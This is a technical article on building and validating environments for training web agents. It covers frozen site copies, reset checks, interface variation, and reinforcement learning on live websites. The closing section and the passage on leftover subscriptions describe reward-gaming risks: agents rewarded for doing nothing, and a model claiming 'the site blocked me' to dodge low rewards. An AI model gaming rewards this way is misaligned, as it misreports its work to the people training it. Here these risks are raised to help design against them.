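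These results don't show how much of the improvement came from freezing the sites. In another experiment, Chae and colleagues trained agents on clones of WebArena's own sites and compared the results with those of PAE, a method that sets its own tasks and relies on a judge model. Training on the clones gave larger and steadier gains, but the tasks, sites and graders all differed. They left reinforcement learning to future work. Successful runs that the clones wrongly mark as failures would do more harm there than in imitation learning.

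### What reinforcement learning adds

An evaluation can run its tasks one after another and reset the site in between, while reinforcement learning needs many rollouts at once, each starting from the same state. Copying a site therefore has to be fast and use few computing resources. Lu and colleagues built WebServ for this purpose and compared it with an ordinary Docker set-up on WebArena's shop.

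With Docker, a new copy of the shop took 8.96 seconds to launch and wrote 6.78 GiB to disk. The shop changes part of one very large file whenever it starts, and Docker's storage then copies the whole file. WebServ uses another container manager, Incus, with a file system that copies only the blocks that change. A launch took 1.78 seconds and wrote 28 MiB. Memory use was about the same, and one large server could run more than 200 copies at a time. A training run the size of *Echoverse*'s, with 6,400 rollouts and a new shop for each, would write about 42 TiB to disk with Docker and about 175 GiB with WebServ.

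WebServ can also copy a site while it is running. A training program could pause a rollout just before a purchase, make eight copies of the site in that state, and try a different next action in each. This isn't possible on a live site, because nobody can return the shop to its state before the purchase.

Even with a separate server for each rollout, two agents can see different things if one looks at a page before it has finished loading. Many web environments wait for a fixed time after each click, which is sometimes too short. WebServ tracks the page's network requests and shows the agent the new page only after no request has been open for a set period, for example half a second. If the page never settles, WebServ returns an error, which the training program can record as a fault in the environment.

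Lu and colleagues tested WebServ with ready-made models and did not train one. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* reports an attempt to train on WebArena with a replica of WebServ's configuration, and the set-up was still fragile. Training there cost roughly twice as much as on ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation, so the paper omits some planned comparisons. WebServ's launch times are therefore better evidence that many copies can fit on one machine than that they will run for weeks without trouble.

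### What still moves in a frozen copy

WebArena's sites have fixed software and data, but people who use them repeatedly have to repair them. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) tested an agent from the French firm H Company on all 812 tasks. They had to fix problems in the map site by hand before they could use it. They also found that changes left by earlier runs could affect later results, which made it impractical to run many tasks in parallel.

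A review of the tasks led to corrections in 71 of them, nearly 9%. Some corrections fixed spelling mistakes, but others changed what counted as success. In one task the reference answer gave 24 orders when the right number was 21, and in another it gave a web address with the wrong sorting option. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections. Without them, and with a judge model comparing the answers, it scored 67.4%.

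Most of these errors were probably there from the start, since an order count in a fixed database shouldn't change. Freezing a site preserves the mistakes in its tasks, but it also keeps corrections valid, whereas on a live site a corrected order count may be wrong again next month.

Agents can also leave a frozen site by following its links to the public internet. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, measured how often this happened in an August 2026 audit of a forum and a classified-ads site. The forum imitates Reddit, and many of its posts link to real web pages. They tested it with tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. Agents spent between 1.05% and 2.13% of their steps on the public internet, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On the classified-ads site, two of the three models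 never left, and the third spent 0.16% of its steps outside.

Because a rollout has many steps, these small percentages add up. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the rollouts on the forum left it at least once. If departures were spread evenly, 21% to 41% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because departures are likely to cluster in tasks that lead agents to those links. Wei and colleagues did not measure how many scores changed as a result, but an agent that leaves the forum sees the live internet, which resetting the container cannot return to an earlier state.

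The same forum also kept changes it should have discarded. The `require_reset` setting in VisualWebArena's tasks is supposed to restore the site, but it does nothing on the forum. When an agent subscribes to a discussion group, the subscription stays in the account's sidebar for all later tasks. Nine of the tasks check that sidebar. In the audit's breakdown by model, agents passed these tasks 37 times, but in 6 of those cases the agent had never visited the group it was supposed to join and passed only because an earlier rollout had subscribed.

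Six successes were enough to change the result of one of the study's comparisons. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, had seemed to do better with a text description of the page alone than with a screenshot added. Three of its text-based successes came from leftover subscriptions, and without them the difference was no longer statistically clear. The audit found no such case among 37 successes on WebArena's own tasks, but its test would miss some. In one rollout that counted as earned, the agent visited a group the account had already joined, saw the "Unsubscribe" button and finished without doing anything else.

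In group-relative training, leftover subscriptions would reward agents for doing nothing. Suppose eight rollouts share the forum and the first one subscribes correctly, silently changing the environment for the rest. A second rollout that stops immediately will then pass too. If any of the others fails, for example by clicking the button and canceling the subscription, stopping immediately gets a positive advantage.

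Some variation remains even when the site's content is the same. Wei and colleagues repeated part of their test on the classified-ads site with the model's randomness switched off, and 12% to 14% of the tasks changed outcome. One cause was that the model provider's servers don't always compute identical results. Another was that the text version of the page includes an internal number for each element, and the browser assigns new numbers each time. When only these numbers were shuffled, the larger model chose a different element in 12.5% of steps, and a smaller model did so in 20%. WebServ avoids this by naming each element after its visible text, so a "Sort by price" button keeps its name from one rollout to the next.

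### A checklist for testing a frozen copy

Published benchmarks don't always show that their resets work. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the evidence for several benchmarks. One clearly reset its container, but there was no equally good evidence that it reset state outside the container. Another's documentation mentioned no check that all the relevant state had been restored. Developers can test their own copies directly. Several of the tests below use a reference solution, a stored sequence of actions known to complete the task.

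1. **Reset twice and compare.** Save the database and files after each reset and look for differences. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sets a strict standard: the same task and seed always produce an initial state that is identical to the last byte.
2. **Make a mess, then reset.** Place an order, upload a file, join a group and change the account settings. Reset the copy and check that every change has gone. This would have exposed the forum's faulty setting.
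3. **Run two rollouts side by side.** Add a shirt to the cart in one and look at the cart in the other, which should be empty.
4. **Grade an agent that does nothing.** Start from a fresh reset, end the rollout at once and run the grader. A pass means that the task is faulty, unless doing nothing is the right answer. Wei and colleagues found one such task on the forum, where the grader checked that three groups were absent from the sidebar but not that the agent had joined the right one.
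5. **Move the machine's date forward by a year.** Run the reference solutions again and check that logins, date pickers and questions about "last month" still work.
6. **Cut off the internet.** Run the reference solutions with outside traffic blocked, and record every request that tries to leave. Then do the same with a real agent, because a reference solution won't click on stray links.
7. **Work out the reference answers again after each reset and rebuild.** Where a program can query the database, compare its result with the stored answer. Any mismatch means that either the data has changed or the answer was wrong to begin with.
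8. **Repeat the same actions and compare what the agent sees.** Run a reference solution ten times and save the page after every step. Differences in element numbers, loading or the order of results can change an agent's choices even when the final state is the same.

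## What frozen copies lose, and how to put variation back

A copy that passes these eight tests shows the agent the same pages in every rollout, which makes the rewards comparable. The objection to frozen copies is that the agent can succeed by learning facts that hold only in that copy instead of learning to shop. For example, it may learn that the size filter is the third item in the left column, then fail to find the filter if the real shop moves it.

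Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulators. A robot trained under one set of simulated colours and lights may fail in a real room, so they randomly vary the textures, lighting and colours during training, a technique called domain randomization. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests how well models find the right element on a screen, likens training on fixed screenshots to training in a simulator whose appearance never changes.

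An agent can be sensitive to such changes even if it has never trained on the copy. *OpenApps* (2025) reports more than 10,000 runs of seven agents on the same apps in eight variations of content and appearance. Success rates differed considerably between variations. For training, the relevant questions are whether practice on one version increases this sensitivity and whether practice on several reduces it.

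### Six versions of three websites

*TimeWarp* tests this most directly. It has three sites: an encyclopedia built from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site in the style of the BBC, and a shop with about 1.18 million real products. Each site has six versions of its interface. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, with some search boxes at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. Versions 3 and 4 imitate designs from the years in between. Version 5 imitates current sites, with pop-up ads and, on the news site, a search field that opens only after a click on an icon. Version 6 has a minimal design.

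All six versions of a site use the same data, so only the interface differs, and the 231 goals and their answers don't change. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, though they could retry the ones they got wrong. The redesigns therefore don't make the tasks noticeably harder for people.

The developers had a strong model, GPT-5, complete the training goals in each version, and trained smaller models to imitate the successful recordings. They then tested the smaller models on goals outside the training set. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, in percent:

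| Recordings used for training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The model trained only on version 1 did progressively worse from version 1 to version 5, where it completed 9.7% of the tasks, about half the untrained model's rate. Training only on version 5 produced roughly the reverse pattern. The model trained on versions 1 to 5 scored 29.7% on version 6, which was not in its training data, and only slightly higher on the versions it was trained on.

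This comparison changes both the amount of data and its variety. There were 128 training goals, so one version supplied at most 128 recordings and five versions supplied up to 640. A shortage of data could explain why training on version 1 gained only one point on version 1, but not why the loss grows with distance from version 1. The test used 103 goals, so a difference of two or three points is only two or three goals and means little.

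Of the other two models, only Llama-3.1 8B gained on version 6. It scored 1% or less before training. Training on version 1 alone improved its scores on every version, and training on versions 1 to 5 raised its score on version 6 to 26.2%. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, got worse on every version after training on version 1, including version 1 itself. Training on versions 1 to 5 repaired that damage but brought no gain on the unseen version 6, where the model scored 27.9%, compared with 29.5% untrained.

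Training on more versions didn't help when the recordings contained only actions. Qwen-3 4B averaged 19.5% after training on the actions from version 6 and 18.5% after training on those from all six versions, both slightly below its average of 20.4% before training. The recordings used for the results in the table also include GPT-5's reasoning, its plan and its notes on what it had found. After training on these full recordings from all six versions, Qwen-3 4B averaged 37.7%.

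These models read each page as text. Agents that work from screenshots may need more variation, because a redesign usually changes a page's appearance more than its underlying code. Qwen-3 VL 8B was not trained on the sites, and its scores varied by 18.8 percentage points between versions when it saw screenshots with numbered elements, and by 8.1 points when it read text.

### More versions or more recordings

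*TimeWarp* also gives a theoretical reason to prefer new versions to more recordings of an old one. Suppose a model trains on k versions with M examples from each. With high probability, its average error on a new version exceeds its training error by at most the sum of two terms, the first proportional to 1/√(kM) and the second to 1/√k. More examples from the same versions shrink only the first term. Going from one version to five reduces the second by 55%.

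The proof treats versions as independent random draws from one pool, but each redesign of a real site builds on the last. It also measures imitation errors rather than task completion, and its constants are too large for the formula to predict a score. The proof supports the direction of the result but can't be used to estimate its size.

Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, used the same three sites to compare a new version of a known site with an entirely new site. They trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on recordings that left out either one version or one site. They then compared these adapters with ones trained only on the missing version or site. These are average success rates, in percent:

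| Model | What training left out | Untrained | Trained on the others | Trained on the missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 4B | A version | 18.3 | 24.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | A site | 22.9 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | A version | 6.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | A site | 7.5 | 8.3 | 15.8 |

Practice on other versions of the same site helped nearly as much as practice on the target version, although it also involved more recordings. Practice on other sites helped much less. A developer who builds six versions of a shop can therefore expect the agent to handle changes to that shop better, but shouldn't expect it to handle a news site.

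Ishmam and colleagues also narrowed the gap between sites without retraining. An agent briefly explores the new site and writes a short manual. A small network then uses the manual to decide how to combine the existing adapters. This raised Qwen's average on unseen sites from 25.4% to 33.8%.

Both studies used imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could worsen overfitting to one copy, because it repeats each task many times and rewards any shortcut that works in that copy. It could also reduce overfitting, because the model tries many routes instead of imitating one.

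### Why plans survive a redesign when clicks do not

A recorded action refers to something on a particular page, such as "click element 31" or "type in the box at the bottom". On the older news site, an agent searches by typing straight into the search box, but in version 5 it has to click an icon first, a step missing from recordings of the older site. The shop's older versions put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs, so a recording that loads a details page and then goes back no longer matches the site.

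A plan describes what the agent has to achieve at each stage, such as searching for an article, opening it, reading its publication date, and comparing that date with another article's. A redesign changes how to carry out each stage, but usually not the stages or their order. The plan doesn't specify clicks, so the agent chooses them based on the current page.

*TimeWarp* collected its recordings this way. Language models drafted a plan for each goal, and a person corrected it and added checkpoints using only one version of the site. GPT-5 then followed the plan in all six versions and succeeded in 757 of 768 cases (98.6%). GPT-5 also had the desired answer, so this rate overstates how well the plan works by itself. In a small trial without human corrections, the success rate fell to between 60% and 70%.

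In a test with 20 goals, correcting a plan took an average of 27 seconds per goal, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds for recording the clicks by hand. The plan needs no further human work when the site changes, whereas someone has to record the clicks again for each new version. For the same reasons, a developer who expects to change the interface should store each reference solution as a plan as well as a script of clicks.

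### How much of the application to copy

New interfaces won't help if the application behind them is too simple. Pandya and colleagues' *Echoverse* calls an environment deep if the agent can complete every workflow the tasks require, from start to finish through the interface, and each workflow leaves a change in the stored data that is precise enough to check.

Whether a copy is deep enough therefore depends on the tasks. A copy of a banking site can leave out any feature that no task uses. A copy of a booking site is too shallow if its tasks require setting the number of guests and the agent can't do that, even if it has many pages.

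Four requirements follow from the definition. Buttons, permissions and error messages must follow the real product's logic. Data must agree across screens and users, so that a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars. Early choices must restrict later ones. And the stored data must determine whether the agent succeeded, rather than the appearance of the screen. The developers also say the workflow should be worth improving, which helps them decide where depth is worth the effort. Before building an application, they turn the target workflows into claims that software can check, and they repair the application until at least 95% of the claims hold.

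To test whether depth matters, they built shallow and deep training environments for two live sites, the recipe collection Allrecipes and the machine-learning site Hugging Face. Tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones an early action changed what the agent could do later. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, trained just enough to operate the browser, and tested each resulting model on the live sites.

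| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before either environment | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environment | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep environment | 85.0% | 65.0% |

The 17-point gain on Hugging Face, about six of 37 tasks, is the stronger result. The model trained on the deep environment also ran out of steps on 9 tasks instead of 15, because it got stuck in loops less often. The five-point drop on Allrecipes is much less certain. That test had a few dozen tasks, so the drop is about two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

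Pandya and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and treat the result as evidence that training in a shallow environment can be worse than no training, not as a measure of how much depth helps. They also note that the two sets of recordings were similar in size but not matched one for one. Both the tasks and the applications differed, so some of the benefit may come from practising longer tasks, which a developer could write without rebuilding the site.

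### One control in many forms

Sometimes an agent fails because of a single part of the page. For example, it finds the right hotel but can't enter the dates in an unfamiliar calendar. Another copy of a booking site would give it only one more calendar to practise on. Pandya and colleagues instead generated 100 small web pages with six types of date picker in ten contexts, such as different kinds of business. For testing, they used ten types that never appeared in training, including scroll wheels and calendars that show dates as a heat map. They did the same for search filters, with 200 training pages covering 20 types of control and nine other types for testing.

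| Training | Unseen date pickers | Unseen filters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Training on both also raised the score on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, from 29.5% to 34.3%. The developers conclude that the models learned a rule rather than a layout, and that each skill helps with the other.

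The gains in the table may simply reflect a model that became better at operating a browser, checking its work and stopping at the right time. Training on filters alone raised the score on unseen date pickers by 16.7 points, compared with 20.0 for training on date pickers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on practising dates. The experiment also had no model that trained on just one form of date picker, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of practice. If a model handles a control badly, training it on many forms of that control is reasonable, but these results don't prove that it needs a hundred.

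### More attempts or more environments

The full Echoverse collection has ten large applications as well as the date and filter pages. After imitation training on all twelve, the model's average test score in those environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. On live sites, reached through a browser service that avoids most blocking, the model's score rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

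The gain was about 31 points in the copies and 3 to 5 on live sites, so most of the improvement did not carry over. This partly supports the objection, but the live tests were also a poor match for the training. The live tests mostly involve finding public information, while the copies train the agent to change data behind a login.

Pandya and colleagues then varied the number of recordings and the number of environments separately. With the environments fixed, increasing the recordings from 6,400 to about 20,000 kept improving scores inside the copies. On live sites, the WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%, both measured without the browser service. When they added environments instead, the WebVoyager score kept rising and was highest with the full set. Their explanation is that a model can learn only a limited amount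 of transferable skill from each environment, and after that, more recordings only improve its performance in that environment.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning on live websites. When they removed half of the subdomains (the narrower categories of site) from the training set, the agent did worse on unseen sites. They ruled out task repetition as the cause, since the agent made only 36,000 attempts across the remaining 150,000 or so tasks and rarely saw one twice.

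Reinforcement learning in frozen copies can transfer too, at least when there are many of them. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) used a language model to generate websites and trained an agent on them with GRPO, giving partial credit for intermediate progress. The agent's success rate rose from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, which tests desktop software, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, which tests phone apps. An agent that had learned only the layouts of the generated sites would have gained little on a desktop or a phone. Echoverse's reinforcement learning run doesn't show whether training transfers to other applications, because its developers report results only for new tasks in the five applications they trained on.

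### Upgrading a copy on purpose

*TimeWarp* estimates that writing six interfaces by hand made each of its sites cost about six times as much as a site with a single version. Open-source software is a cheaper source of variation because its developers have already written the later versions.

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) used GitLab's official upgrade procedure to make copies of WebArena's code-hosting site on GitLab versions 16.11 and 18.9. The original site runs version 15.7. The upgrade kept the projects, issues and users, but the researchers still had to check that each task's starting data and grader worked on the new version, or reconstruct them. They did this for all 180 tasks that use only GitLab.

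The interface changed in ways that matter to an agent. In version 15.7, a user opens a project's history by clicking a link that shows the number of commits (saved changes), such as "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a button labelled "History" instead. In version 18.9, the button is in a different place and its code includes a fixed identifier that automated browsers can use to find it. A stored click on the link would fail after the upgrade to 16.11, but the instruction "open the commit history" would still be correct.

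El Hattami and colleagues used the upgrades to test stored memories rather than trained weights, and kept the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex, throughout. They compared three systems that save lessons or procedures from earlier tasks. AWM saves workflows, and ReasoningBank saves general lessons. SKILL.nb saves each step as a written instruction and, if the step has proved reliable, also as code. It checks the page before and after running the code, and falls back on the instruction if a check fails. Each system ran on the newer GitLab versions twice, once starting with an empty memory and once with the memory it had built on version 15.7.

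| Memory system | 16.11, empty memory | 16.11, memory from 15.7 | 18.9, empty memory | 18.9, memory from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

With old memories, AWM and ReasoningBank scored 11 to 14 points lower, while SKILL.nb scored about the same. SKILL.nb's fallback on written instructions probably explains the difference, for the same reason that plans still work after a redesign. The drop reflects a lack of new lessons as well as the harm from outdated ones, because systems that started with an empty memory could add to it as they worked through the tasks, while systems with old memories had to discard anything new after each task.

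Nearly all of the loss had appeared by version 16.11, and the longer jump to 18.9 added little. GitLab introduced a new navigation menu in version 16.0 and rearranged the project page in 16.11. Most of the 180 tasks involve projects or repositories. A developer should therefore choose an upgrade that changes the pages the tasks use, rather than simply the latest release.

To use this method for training, a developer would upgrade a copy once, work out the reference answers again, and save the result as another frozen version. Both versions then stay fixed, so the change is not environment drift. The new version may be easier or harder than the old one, so a higher pass rate after an upgrade doesn't mean the model has improved. All three systems did better on the newer GitLab versions when they started with an empty memory, perhaps because buttons there are easier for automated browsers to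 identify.

### What to vary first

If the agent will work on sites it has never seen, a developer should add more applications first, provided each one supports its tasks from start to finish. This option has the broadest evidence. Adding environments improved results in Echoverse, which used imitation learning, and removing them worsened results in Bai and colleagues' reinforcement learning. The adapters also transferred poorly between sites. Chae and colleagues built 97 clones for a few dollars each, so adding applications may not be expensive, although the clones' faulty graders would need repair.

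If the agent will mainly use a few known applications, new interface versions should come first. The evidence comes from three small sites and from imitation learning, but the effect was large for two of the three models. Versions that differ widely will probably help more than small restylings. Across versions of the *TimeWarp* shop, the average number of elements an agent could click or fill in ranged from 4.4 to 34.7 per page, and the text version of a page ranged from 769 to 3,069 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Across versions of the encyclopedia, these measures varied by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. A developer can measure these differences before starting a full set of training runs.

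Smaller changes, such as new icons, labels and positions, are easy to generate and useful for diagnosis, but there is less evidence that training on them helps. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulator that changes icons, text labels or positions separately while the task stays the same. A developer could run the current model on each variant to see which kind of change lowers its score, then add that kind to training.

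Agents that call APIs need different variations. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to them by adding irrelevant tools, misleading information about which tool to choose, temporary errors, and noise in users' requests and tool descriptions. None of these changes should alter what counts as success. If a developer also varies the data, such as the shop's prices, a program has to compute a new reference answer for each version.

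In group-relative training, all the rollouts in a group should use the same version. Suppose four rollouts use an easy version and three succeed, while four use a hard version and one succeeds. If all eight form one group, the average reward is 0.5 and every success gets an advantage of +0.5. If each version has its own group, a success gets +0.25 on the easy version and +0.75 on the hard one. Mixing the versions makes the comparison noisier, because part of each advantage reflects which version the rollout got, though it doesn't reverse the direction of training on average.

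Training should alternate between versions instead of finishing one before starting the next. *TimeWarp* found that models trained on version 6 and then on version 1 got worse at version 6. It also makes sense to keep one version out of training and test on it regularly. If scores rise on the training versions but fall on that one, the model is learning details specific to the training copies.

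## Training on live websites

A developer who wants more variety than a few frozen copies provide could train the agent on real websites. They cost nothing to build, there are millions of them, and the agent will eventually have to work on them. Two projects that included Microsoft researchers trained agents on live websites, and the agents improved a great deal, although Pandya and colleagues, also at Microsoft Research, argue that reinforcement learning can't use such sites.

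### The case against live websites

Pandya and colleagues list five requirements that reinforcement learning places on an environment, and argue that live websites meet none of them:

1. Exact reset. Every rollout of a task should start from the same state, but listings, dates and layouts on a live site change between rollouts.
2. Episode volume. Training needs a great many rollouts, and site owners slow down or block automated visitors long before the traffic reaches that level.
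3. Trustworthy reward. Visitors can't see a live site's database, so a judge model has to infer from screenshots whether the agent succeeded.
4. Stationarity. A task should mean the same thing at the end of a training run as at the start, which a redesign or a new set of listings can prevent.
5. Safety of destructive actions. On a real account, a mistaken payment or deletion can't be undone.

Amazon Science makes a similar argument for simulated websites, which its researchers call gyms. On the open web, a half-trained agent might delete data or buy a $5,000 item. Amazon's list of what a gym needs, like Microsoft's, includes reliable grading and stable infrastructure. It adds realistic pages and varied data, which are two advantages of real websites.

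Safety is the hardest of the five requirements to get around. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on their synthetic applications, and 288 of the 353 training tasks required the agent to change stored data, for example by sending a message. On a real site, every rollout of a messaging task would need an account and would leave a real message behind. The training raised the model's average score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%, but most of the training tasks would have been unsafe to run on live sites.

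The two approaches differ less in their reward requirements. Pandya and colleagues also use a language model for the final check, though it only has to compare the outcome with a reference from the database. A second judge model rewards individual steps based on screenshots, much as a judge on a live site would.

### Two training runs on live websites

Bai and colleagues built WebGym by merging ten existing sets of web tasks. They used GPT-4o to write a list of facts to check for each task and to split some of the harder tasks into easier ones. The training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, although about half the tasks are on 20 sites. In one task, the agent must find the product code of a particular laminate benchtop on a manufacturer's site.

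Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads screenshots, from 26.2% to 42.9% on a test of 1,167 tasks. Each test task was on a different website, and none of those websites appeared in training. Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking scored 27.1% and 29.8% on the same test.

*OpenWebRL* (June 2026) used a model half that size and far fewer tasks. Its researchers filtered WebGym's tasks and had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, attempt 15,601 of them four times each. From the successful attempts they chose 412 recordings on 70 websites, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, all on live sites. These are the success rates on three sets of live test tasks:

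| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 32.0% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| After imitating 412 recordings | 47.0% | 60.2% | 48.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| The 235B model that made the recordings | 63.7% | 66.4% | 56.7% |

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so the 67.0% score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The lead over the 235B model could be due to chance, but the 20-point gain from reinforcement learning is too large for that. The researchers obtained these scores with a hosted browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. Of the 100 failed attempts they examined from runs without the service, 51 failed because of access or environment problems, such as pages that did not load. Another 27 failed because of weak reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 because of mistakes in reading or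 using the page, and 9 because of unclear tasks or judge errors.

The training method also mattered. In another experiment, *OpenWebRL* trained the same starting model on live sites, but only by having it imitate its own successful rollouts. The model's success rate fell below 30%, whereas group-relative training raised it above 50%. Both figures exclude tasks cut short by site faults. *OpenWebRL* classifies WebGym's method as also learning only from successes, yet WebGym's agent improved, so the size and variety of the task set may affect which methods work.

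None of these studies directly compared training on live and synthetic sites. Imitation training in the Echoverse applications raised Online-Mind2Web scores by only about 3 points, but the models, training methods and tasks all differed from *OpenWebRL*'s. Much of the difference in results could be because *OpenWebRL*'s training tasks resemble the test, as both consist mainly of finding things on public sites.

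An older experiment suggests that training on saved pages also has drawbacks. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested MindAct, a model trained in 2023 on saved web pages. On saved pages, MindAct chose the right step 44.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 28.4% of the time. On the live sites in 2024, MindAct reached 25.5% of the milestones that the tasks required, and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The comparison used only 40 tasks. Changes to the sites are only one possible cause of MindAct's weaker live results, because live sites also allow routes that saved pages don't.

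### Why moving websites did less damage than expected

The argument for stationarity assumes that training repeats each task thousands of times. *OpenWebRL* collected about 54,000 rollouts over roughly 2,200 tasks, or about 25 per task. It ran them in groups of five, so each task came up about five times. WebGym's agent rarely saw a task twice. If the agent attempts a task only on one afternoon, weekly changes to the site do little harm.

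Group-relative training compares rollouts only within a group, so a site only needs to stay the same while that group runs. *OpenWebRL* limits each rollout to ten minutes. If the five rollouts in a group start close together, a price would have to change within minutes to distort the comparison. Sites that show every visitor a different selection of products still add noise.

Neither project needs a stored price to grade a shopping task. In *OpenWebRL*, the judge receives the instruction, the agent's answer, its actions and three recent screenshots. If a shirt's price rises from $24 to $29, the new price appears in the screenshots, and the judge can accept $29. This avoids stale reference answers but makes the reward depend on how accurately the judge checks the answer against the screenshots. In one example, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to a given postcode. The site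 searched around a different town, Quincy in Washington State, and the agent reported a dentist there who was "0.2 miles away". The judge rejected the answer because the screenshots still showed Quincy.

Both projects also collected enough rollouts despite the limits that site owners set. WebGym can collect 1,800 rollouts in 30 minutes. These average 13.2 steps each, so it takes about 13 steps per second. If training drew tasks evenly from the whole set, each of the 20 most common sites would receive about one action every three seconds. That is light traffic for a large shop, although one action can load many files. Running the same number of rollouts on a single website would be much more likely to trigger a block.

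A live website can't be reset exactly, but starting a new browser for each rollout clears the cookies and the shopping basket, which is most of what a visitor without an account can change. These projects mostly avoid safety problems by choosing tasks that don't need an account. One *OpenWebRL* task, for example, ends when the agent adds a pair of clogs to the basket. This approach can't teach an agent to manage someone's email or pay a bill.

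### How OpenWebRL kept its rollouts usable

Much of the work went into the software around the browser. In the order in which a task meets them, the main measures were:

1. Remove unstable sites. Before training, the researchers dropped tasks on unstable or rarely visited websites, tasks that overlapped with the tests, and near-duplicates.
2. Isolate each rollout. Every rollout has its own browser in a sandbox (a closed-off set of computing resources), so a crash or an old cookie can't affect another rollout. Between 80 and 100 sandboxes run at once.
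3. Retry. The program tries several times to open the first page, because connections often fail briefly. It also allows two retries when a later browser step fails.
4. Set separate time limits. The browser has 45 seconds to respond to a step, the model has 30 seconds to reply, and the whole rollout has 600 seconds. Starting the browser and taking a screenshot have limits of their own. One slow page therefore can't use up the whole rollout, and the log shows which part was slow.
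5. Tell the agent what happened. After each action, the agent gets a short message, for example that a click had no visible effect or that a page failed to load. In a version with shorter rollouts, removing these messages lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 65.0% to 57.0%.
6. Record why the rollout ended. The categories include a finished task, too many steps, an overlong reply, a badly formatted action, a browser error, a sandbox failure and a failed start.
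7. Keep a list of blocked hosts. When a site repeatedly can't be reached or turns automated visitors away, the program can add its address to a list that later training avoids.

Only the messages in step 5 were tested separately. The evidence for the other measures is that the whole system worked, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

Removing unstable and blocked sites also changes what the agent learns. It trains on sites that load reliably and accept automated visitors, but encounters the other kinds when people use it. Developers can count the sites they remove by type to see whether a whole category, such as airlines or ticket sellers, has disappeared from training.

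### When a rollout is invalid and when it has failed

A rollout fails when the agent had a fair chance to complete the task and didn't, and it should earn a low reward. If something outside the agent's control stopped it from completing the task, the rollout is invalid. The developer learns nothing about the agent from an invalid rollout, so that rollout should have no effect on the model.

In *OpenWebRL*, the training program can exclude a rollout from the update if the judge times out or the infrastructure fails. Rollouts that end in a browser error or run out of steps get a reward of 0 without going to the judge, and repeated formatting errors get −1. A browser error therefore penalises the model when other rollouts in the same group succeed.

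Akkil and colleagues give a clearer rule for evaluations. They allow a retry only if the failure clearly has an external cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage. Errors in reasoning or navigation count as failures, and so do bugs in the agent's own software. The rule also suits training, and the table applies it there.

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The sandbox crashed or the judge timed out | Invalid |
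| The site showed a CAPTCHA or a rate-limit page before the agent could start | Invalid |
| The agent used up its steps while pages repeatedly failed to load | Invalid |
| The agent used up its steps on pages that worked | Failed |
| The agent chose the wrong product or ignored a filter | Failed |
| The agent wrote an action that the browser could not read | Failed |
| The agent left the required website and met a block elsewhere | Failed |

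The verdict should come from the browser's records, not the agent's answer. If the training program accepted "the site blocked me" as a reason for an invalid verdict, the model could avoid a low reward on any hard task by writing that sentence. The cause of the failure also has to be outside the agent's control. An agent that triggers a rate limit by reloading a page fifty times has made a mistake, and an invalid verdict would give it no reason to stop doing so.

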